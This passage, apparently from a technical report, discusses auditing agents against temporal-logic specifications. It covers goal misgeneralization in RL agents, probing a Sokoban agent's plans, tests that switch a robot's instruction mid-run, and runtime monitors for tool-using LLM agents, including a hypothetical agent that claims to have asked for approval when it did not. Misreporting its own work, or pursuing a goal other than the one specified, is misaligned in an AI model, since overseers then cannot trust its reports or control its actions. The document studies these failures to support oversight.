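Sub-goals can cause the same confusion. In Keys and Chests, also by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. If the task's propositions included "key collected", an overseer would see repeated successes from an agent that had learned to treat the keys as its goal.

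Shah and colleagues give an example that more closely resembles an LTL task. An agent has to visit colored spheres in a particular order, which it doesn't know in advance. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it, so the training records would have listed the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though its input included past rewards that showed it was making mistakes.

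The new situation can look ordinary. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept choosing shields over apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

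The CoinRun agent's own estimates of success would give an overseer poor warning that a sub-goal had become unreachable. These estimates came from its critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions near the end of the level, and that the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. The policy's behavior didn't match the critic's estimates either. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it.

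These experiments apply only partly to agents such as LTL2Action. The CoinRun agent had one task and no description of it, whereas an LTL agent trains on a huge variety of formulas. The LTL agents discussed earlier completed nearly all of their formulas, which is good evidence that they use their input, because an agent that ignored its formula could not do this. They may still have learned the wrong meaning for a proposition. If every green zone in training were next to a wall, an agent could learn to go to walls when the formula mentions green. Shah and colleagues point out that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

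More recently, researchers have looked for training methods that make such failures less likely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training on randomized levels with methods based on regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and what the agent earns there. Levels with the coin in an unusual place may be rare, but an agent that ignores the coin has high regret on them, so these methods train the agent more on such levels. In grid worlds, the resulting agents were more robust to goal misgeneralization, though the methods did not always find the policy that the theory recommends. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict, from an agent's training history, which goal it will pursue in new situations.

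### Reading plans inside a network

Another approach is to examine the network directly, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. The agent learned by trial and error and had no built-in planning procedure. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen.

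The probes did much better than similar classifiers that received only the board, which suggests that the agent had worked out its future moves internally. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate as it kept computing.

A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. While it played, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each kind and repeated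 the test with random vectors of similar size:

| Layer of the network | Agent's own route | Same, random vectors | Route of a box | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random vectors varied widely between sets, but the trained vectors were better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the plans influence what the agent does.

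Such a probe could give an overseer information that the record lacks. If the parcel robot's remaining formula still contained ¬d U l, and a probe showed a planned route straight to the door, the overseer could stop the robot before it made a permanent mistake. Examining the network may also explain why a sub-goal stays open. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a Sokoban network that fails on a 40 × 40 level because its plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers adjusted the network's weights so that the plan extended further, the agent solved the level. A record of the failed run would show only that the boxes had not reached their targets.

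Probes also have limits. They worked well in Sokoban partly because each square of the board corresponds to a fixed position in the network. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. A planned route also doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. A probe on the CoinRun agent during training would presumably have shown a route to the coin.

A network can even represent the right goal without acting on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines robot policies that still go for the original object after researchers change the instruction to name another one. It tests whether probes can recover the new target from the policies' activations. An overseer who found the right target with a probe would still need to check that this representation affected the robot's actions.

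### Replacing the formula during a run

A more direct test of whether the formula controls the policy is to change the formula and nothing else. For the parcel robot, it could work like this:

1. Let the robot sign the log. Its remaining formula is now (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p), so it should head for the shelf.
2. Pause halfway along the corridor and save the state of the simulator.
3. Continue from that state with the same formula.
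4. Restore the state, replace the formula with ¬h U d, and continue again. The robot should now head for the door.
5. Repeat from many positions and with many pairs of formulas that call for different actions.

If the robot goes to the shelf in both cases, the formula isn't controlling its choice of destination. The test also needs a control that replaces the old formula with an equivalent one, such as (¬d U p) ∧ (¬h U d). If the robot changed direction there, the policy would be sensitive to how the task is written.

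During ordinary runs, progression changes the agent's formula only when something relevant has happened. A robot that turns toward the door after picking up the parcel could therefore be responding to the new formula or to the weight in its gripper. Replacing the formula without such an event separates the two explanations.

The test also covers situations that standard training leaves out. Jackermeier and colleagues, like Vaezipoor and colleagues, draw a new task at the start of each episode, so the agent sees a formula only in positions it can reach while working on that task. An abrupt change can produce a combination of position and formula that never came up in training.

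A limited search of the literature found no test of this kind on an agent that takes LTL formulas as input, though someone may have run one. The closest results come from robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *DeRail* (2026) reports what happened when researchers changed the instruction partway through a task, for example from picking up a red block to picking up a blue one. The table shows how often five robot policies completed the new task on one set of simulated tasks:

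| Policy | Change at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

The policies could do the old and new tasks well separately. After the instruction changed, some robots still finished the old task, and others drifted toward an object that neither instruction had mentioned. The researchers also trained a policy on the instruction "remain still". When they gave this instruction as the gripper was closing in on an object, the robot often went on to grasp it.

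In these failures, the robots seemed to respond to what they saw. In their training data, a gripper close to a block nearly always went on to grasp it. Lingering memory doesn't explain the failures, because the researchers cleared the policies' stored context and discarded any actions already planned. A policy without memory, such as LTL2Action's, could in principle learn the same behavior, because its choices also depend on both the current state and the task.

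The new instruction did have some effect. The *DeRail* researchers asked the same policy what it would do under the new instruction and under the interfering one, then exaggerated the difference:

a = a_new + w(a_new − a_old)

Here a_new and a_old are the two predicted actions, and the weight w grows as the robot gets closer to the usual path for the interfering task. When several tasks interfere, the method adds a correction for each. On a harder set of tasks, this raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% when the change came between steps 15 and 21.

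A simpler test gives the wrong instruction from the start. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports experiments in which a robot receives the instruction for another task, while the scene and the test for success stay the same. If the robot still succeeds, it didn't need the instruction. The paper measures this with

language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

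For the same policy, this share ranged from 2% on some groups of tasks to 100% on others. An auditor could calculate a "formula share" for an LTL agent in the same way. If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs with the right formula and 60% with a wrong one, the share is one third, so most of its successes are weak evidence that it follows formulas. The share can overstate the formula's importance, because a wrong formula may itself cause some failures.

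Shares may be low partly because the agent can infer the task from the scene alone. *InstructMove* (2026) found that a robot often grasped something even when its instruction named no valid target. *Language2Drive* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for driving models. If each training scene comes with one demonstration and one matching instruction, a policy can learn to copy the demonstration without using the instruction. LTL agents usually train with random formulas in random environments, so they have less opportunity to learn this shortcut. This is a reason to expect them to do better than the robots in *DeRail*, but the test is still needed.

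### Checking language-model agents

Language-model agents act largely by calling tools, such as programs that search files or send email. Each call is already a discrete event that software can log, so temporal rules are easier to apply here than to a robot's camera images. Let r mean "the agent reads a confidential file", s "the agent sends an email outside the company" and a "the user approves". The rule

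G(r → (¬s W a))

prohibits outside email after a confidential file until the user approves. Once the agent has read such a file, the remaining formula contains ¬s W a, and an email without approval makes it false.

*AgentLTL* (2026) presents a system that scores an agent's sequence of tool calls against rules in first-order LTL. This logic adds variables for data, so a rule can refer to the same file in two different calls. The paper shows two runs in which an agent correctly answers a question about code using different tool calls. A rule about procedure can distinguish these runs, even though both would pass a test of the answer. The score comes from a fixed calculation rather than another language model's judgment, which could vary from one check to the next.

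*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections for testing the security of such agents. The researchers passed the recorded behavior to MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic with variables and time limits, and compared different rules on the same runs without rerunning the agents. The labels therefore depended on what the creators of those collections chose to record. The paper concludes that the method's value depends as much on what the traces contain as on what the logic can express.

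In the email rule, for example, the monitor can't determine whether s is true if the log contains the name of the email tool but not the recipient's address. If the agent sends the message through a general command line, the log may contain no email call. A monitor's detection rate therefore depends partly on the log, and a high rate on well-recorded attacks may not carry over to a system with poorer records.

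Conversations need an extra step, because a program has to decide which propositions each message makes true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which translates messages into propositions and checks them against rules about what must have happened earlier. The translation can bring back the labelling errors discussed in the last section, even if the rules are exact. The survey adds that ordinary temporal logic can't directly express a limit on a rate, such as the share of false alarms over a recent period, so those rules need a language that supports counting.

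A monitor can also prevent violations. When the agent proposes a tool call, a program labels it, and the system refuses the call if it would make the remaining formula false. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which restricts what the language model can generate so that its calls obey the rules. The paper reports 100% conformance and 0% harm on its benchmarks. These figures measure how well the system prevents violations of the rules it was given, not how often a monitor would notice harmful behavior in an unrestricted agent. Prevention is harder for a robot, because its detector may report what the gripper has done only afterward.

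External records also have an advantage over probes, which require access to the network and have to be trained for each network. An overseer can use external records to audit a company's agent without seeing its weights, and two auditors with the same formula and labels should reach the same result. The overseer also doesn't have to believe the agent's account of its own work. If a language model writes that it asked for approval but the approval system has no record of the request, the label should not contain the proposition *a*.

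For the same reason, the record can reveal that an agent has the wrong goal even if nobody understands that goal. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, F c stays open. When the other agent follows its partner to the wrong sphere, a formula that specifies the order becomes false immediately. But the overseer learns of the problem only when it happens, possibly after thousands of training runs with perfect records.

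## Can people write and read these formulas correctly?

An audit compares a record with its formula, so it can't reveal that the formula doesn't mean what its author intended. Such errors are common even among people who know the logic. In one study, researchers with experience of LTL made mistakes in 28% of their translations from English. In other experiments, people checking rules for a robot often approved ones that allowed it to fail.

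### What the parcel formula allows

Someone who writes (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ (¬d U l) probably has an ordinary delivery in mind. As earlier examples showed, the formula also allows the robot to enter the hazard during the delivery step or later, and to collect and deliver in the same step. Even a single step labelled {p, l, d, h} completes the task.

Small changes to the formula, shown earlier, can rule out the shared steps. To protect the robot on its way home, the author can add a proposition b, "the robot is back at its charging station", and replace ¬h U d with ¬h U (d ∧ (¬h U b)). But the task then also requires the robot to return, so if it delivers the parcel and its battery dies on the way back, the record will show the task as unfinished. The author has to decide whether that is right.

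### Success without a test

Suppose a robot has to respond to calls for help during a shift. Let t mean "someone calls", r "the robot responds" and g "the shift ends". A designer writes

(t → F r) U g

intending "until the shift ends, every call gets a response". If nobody calls, the labels {}, {}, {g} make the formula true, because t → F r holds at every step without a call. The record shows a completed task, but the robot may be unable to respond to anyone. This is called vacuous satisfaction.

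A program can detect it by replacing F r with false and progressing the new formula through the same labels. Since t → false is equivalent to ¬t, the new formula is ¬t U g, which means "nobody calls before the shift ends". If the new formula also becomes true, the requirement to respond made no difference to the result. For the labels {t}, {r}, {g}, the original formula becomes true and the new one false, so the response mattered.

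The program only needs to try replacing F r with false, because F r is not under a negation. Making F r harder to satisfy can therefore only make the whole formula harder to satisfy, and no formula is harder to satisfy than false. For a part under a negation, the program would try true instead.

Another problem with this formula is that progressing it through {t}, {g} leaves F r, so the robot may respond long after the shift has ended.

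A vacuity check doesn't show how hard a requirement was to meet. In the parcel run {p}, {l}, {d}, replacing ¬h with false makes the formula false at the first step. The ban on the hazard therefore counts as relevant, even if the hazard was in another building.

Other checks can take place before the run. *STLSat* (2026) presents a satisfiability checker for signal temporal logic (STL), which applies operators such as F and G to measured quantities like speed over set time intervals. The paper also describes earlier work that turned questions about vacuity and redundancy in STL into satisfiability problems. In the parcel task, the same approach can show that an added requirement, F d, is redundant, because (¬h U d) ∧ ¬F d is unsatisfiable. When requirements conflict, some tools can also find a smallest set that can't be satisfied together, so the author knows where to look.

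### Common mistakes in LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

They first had 90 students on a logic course write and answer questions, then used the most revealing ones to test three more groups. The table shows how often people made mistakes when translating in each direction:

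| Translation | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

All the researchers had used or studied LTL before, and most worked at least partly in formal methods, the mathematical study of whether systems are correct. Each answered only a few questions, so their 28% is based on 58 answers. The 57 students were encouraged to check the syntax of their formulas but asked not to check the meaning. Their error rate shows that a syntax check does little to ensure a formula means what its writer intended.

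The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G. Under the earlier rule for a language-model agent, G(r → (¬s W a)), an agent that has read a confidential file may not send outside email until the user approves. Without the G, the rule applies only to the first step. If the agent doesn't read a confidential file at that step, the remaining formula becomes true and the monitor stops checking. An overseer who saw "true" after one step would have good reason to suspect the formula.

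The until operator (U) caused trouble in several ways. When translating into English, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud treated it as weak until, which doesn't require the right-hand side ever to become true. Someone who reads ¬d U p this way would think a robot could satisfy it by never moving. Others believed x has to become false in x U y when y becomes true. On that reading, ¬h U d would require the robot to enter the hazard as it delivers.

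Some people also assumed that a condition stays the same until the formula mentions a change. If p means "the gripper is holding the parcel" and d means "the robot delivers the parcel", they might expect F(p ∧ X F d) to require the robot to hold the parcel until delivery. The formula only requires the robot to hold the parcel at one step and deliver it at a later one.

Another common answer was (G red) U ¬red, which is equivalent to ¬red. A trace that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because the right-hand side is true immediately and the left-hand side never has to hold. The formula is therefore satisfiable, although Greenman and colleagues describe it as unsatisfiable.

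Clearer keywords can help. The students used a version of LTL with English keywords, in which X was originally called "after". Some misunderstood this word, and the results suggested that renaming it "next_state" helped. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) later extended the work to LTLf and provides tests that people can use in class or on their own. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor, based on this research, that covers the mistaken belief that x must stop when y starts.

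### Approving a robot's rules

People who approve a specification have to consider everything it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 people could do this, including some recruited from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a map and a set of STL rules for the robot's movements. The participant had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

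On average, participants were right in 45% of cases, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, meaning that every permitted plan would win. Someone who always answered "valid" would be right about half the time, slightly more often than the participants were.

Participants mostly made the more dangerous mistake of approving rules that allowed the robot to lose. They tended to recognize valid rules, but they judged these faulty ones wrongly more often than correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A person checking the parcel formula this way would think of {p}, {l}, {d} and approve it, without considering {p, l, d, h}.

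Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but scores varied widely among the 13 people who reported it. They were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore don't fully explain the difficulty. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable to people, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

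*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. In a similar game, 55 participants judged whether rules were valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. One group only read the rules. Two other groups had to draw supporting paths before answering. They needed three permitted paths that won to call the rules valid, or one permitted path that lost to call them invalid. A program told one of these groups whether each path followed the rules.

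Accuracy was 62% for the group that only read the rules, 66% for the group that drew paths without feedback, and 67% for the group that drew paths with feedback. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate.

Drawing three winning paths may have reinforced the original problem, because people could do it without looking for a losing one. One participant instead imagined a "suicidal" robot trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing paths, or having a program find them.

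Both experiments used short sessions and artificial tasks, and many participants were new to formal logic, so more practice might help. In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) present a browser game in which players can cast a spell only when its temporal formula is true. They designed it as a first introduction and do not report a test of how much players learn. Neither the game's cards nor the rules in Hurley and colleagues' experiment use "until", the operator on which the parcel formula depends, so neither shows how well people can learn it.

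None of these experiments tested people on the remaining formula during a run. Reading it to find out what the robot still has to do is probably closer to translating LTL into English, which people did fairly well. But someone has to approve the original formula before the run, and that resembles the harder task that Siu and colleagues studied.

### Translating English automatically

A language model can write the formula for the user, but someone still has to check that it is the right one. In *Supplementary Material to Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 six recipes from a cooking game with their LTL translations, then asked it to translate a seventh, which called for a banana, a red hot pepper and a yellow potato. A larger version of GPT-3 produced the expected formula, while a smaller one included the propositions "zucchini_fry_player"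 and "banana_is_frozen". These models are several generations old, so the example is weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes.

The smaller model's formula was well-formed, with its operators and brackets in the right places, but it used at least one proposition that the system cannot detect. A program can check a formula's syntax and its propositions without knowing what the user meant.

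The third standard is equivalence to the intended meaning. The larger model's formula matched the one the researchers expected, but that formula has the form

F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ

and therefore doesn't specify any order. The recipe lists chopping the banana before frying it, while the formula also accepts frying it first. The game's own rules may prevent this, but a kitchen robot with the same formula could do the steps in the wrong order.

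A translation can also be too strict. Tuli and colleagues translate the game's instruction to check the cookbook as X c, where c means "the cookbook is examined". This formula is false unless the agent examines the cookbook at the very next step, although the English instruction sets no deadline.

Researchers can measure a translation system's accuracy by comparing its output with a reference formula. They should test whether the two formulas are equivalent, because comparing their text would reject correct answers written differently. The score still depends on the reference. In Greenman and colleagues' study, the intended translation of "Blue will turn on" was F blue, but some people reasonably took the sentence to mean that the blue light is off now and comes on later. A dataset with F blue as its only reference formula would count that reading as an error.

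In ordinary use, there is no reference formula to compare with. A user who already had the right formula would not need a translation.

### Asking about cases that differ

One way to find out what a user means is to list several possible formulas and ask about traces on which they disagree. Suppose the instruction is "stay out of the hazard until you deliver". Four possible translations treat three runs differently:

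| Formula | Hazard and delivery in the same step | Delivery, then hazard | No hazard and no delivery, forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬h U d | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| ¬h U (d ∧ ¬h) | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| ¬h W d | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| F d ∧ G ¬h | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The program can choose among these four formulas by asking the user two questions about what the robot may do, so the user never has to read a formula. It first asks whether the robot may enter the hazard in the same step as it delivers. If the user says yes, the program asks whether a robot that never delivers is acceptable, which separates ¬h U d from ¬h W d. If the user says no, it asks whether the robot may enter the hazard after delivering, which separates the other two.

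*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops a framework for such questions and illustrates it with LTLf. The framework can include a model of the environment that rules out infeasible traces, so the program need not ask about events that can't happen. The method can still select the wrong formula if the right one isn't on the list. For instance, none of the four formulas above prohibits the hazard only until the robot returns to its charging station.

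The evidence for other remedies is weaker:

- **Translating the formula back into English.** Siu and colleagues' text format was a fairly literal version of this, and it did not significantly improve accuracy. A short paraphrase can also hide the problem. Both ¬h U d and ¬h W d might come back as "stay out of the hazard until you deliver", which is the sentence the user started with. A more useful version would add that delivery is required and that the hazard is allowed from that step on.
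- **Generating example traces.** *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that produces an example satisfying a given formula. The researchers used it while writing formulas for critical driving scenarios and found it helpful despite their own background in logic, but they do not report a controlled test. For the parcel formula, the shortest example is a single label containing p, l and d, which immediately shows that everything can happen at once. A more typical example, such as {p}, {l}, {d}, would show the author nothing unexpected.
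- **Correcting the formula interactively.** STL Debugger is meant for repeated use, with the author revising the formula after each example. The closest controlled evidence comes from Hurley and colleagues' feedback group, whose accuracy was not significantly higher. However, the feedback concerned the participants' paths, and they could not revise the rules. Only one person in that group expressed confusion or frustration afterward, compared with eight in the group that drew paths without feedback.

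Siu and colleagues propose letting people choose among several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one, which could make them less inclined to say yes. Distinguishing questions fit that proposal, but the experiments described here did not test such questions.

### Showing what remains

Even if the original formula is right, an overseer may misread the remaining one. In the parcel task, suppose that the first label is {l}. The robot still has to collect the parcel and deliver it, and it has to avoid the hazard until delivery. A program could display this in four ways:

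| Display | What the overseer sees after {l} | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw formula | (false ∨ (¬false ∧ (¬h U d))) ∧ (false ∨ (¬false ∧ (¬d U p))) ∧ (true ∨ (¬false ∧ (¬d U l))) | readability |
| Simplified formula | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) | the fact that the robot has signed the log |
| Checklist | log signed; parcel not collected; delivery not made | the required order and the ban on the hazard |
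| Automaton diagram | the current state, with arrows for possible events | readability in large tasks, and combined events if it shows only single ones |

The raw formula includes all the requirements, but it still contains l, so an overseer in a hurry might conclude that the robot has yet to sign the log. The simplified formula avoids this, but the overseer has to know that U requires delivery and allows the hazard from the delivery step on.

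A checklist is the easiest to read, and for some tasks it leaves nothing out. Tuli and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to get a carrot and an apple, (F carrot) ∧ (F apple). After it gets the carrot, the remaining formula is F apple. Because the order doesn't matter, a checklist with "carrot" ticked off gives the same information.

For the parcel task, the same kind of list could cause a failure. It shows collection and delivery as two open items, so an overseer might send the robot to the door first because the door is closer. The delivery would make ¬d U p false, and the robot could not undo this. The list needs two more lines, "collect the parcel no later than delivery" and "stay out of the hazard until delivery". "No later than" is needed because the formula allows both events in the same step.

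An automaton diagram shows the consequences of each event. From the current state, the arrow for {p} leads to ¬h U d, while those for {d} and {h} lead to failure. However, a diagram with arrows only for single events omits the label {p, d}, which completes the task at once. The full diagram also quickly becomes too large to read. If the robot had to collect ten items before delivery, the diagram would need 1,026 states, including success and failure. Showing only the current state and the arrows leaving it would solve the size problem. Each state should show the formula still to be satisfied, as in Abate and colleagues' automata.

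For the parcel robot, a reasonable display would show the longer checklist and the consequences of the next event, and keep the simplified formula available for checking. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment preferred text but did not do significantly better with it, so overseers' preferences are not enough to choose a display. A designer could test overseers by showing them the display after {l} and asking whether the robot may deliver now, whether it still has to sign the log, and when it may enter the hazard.
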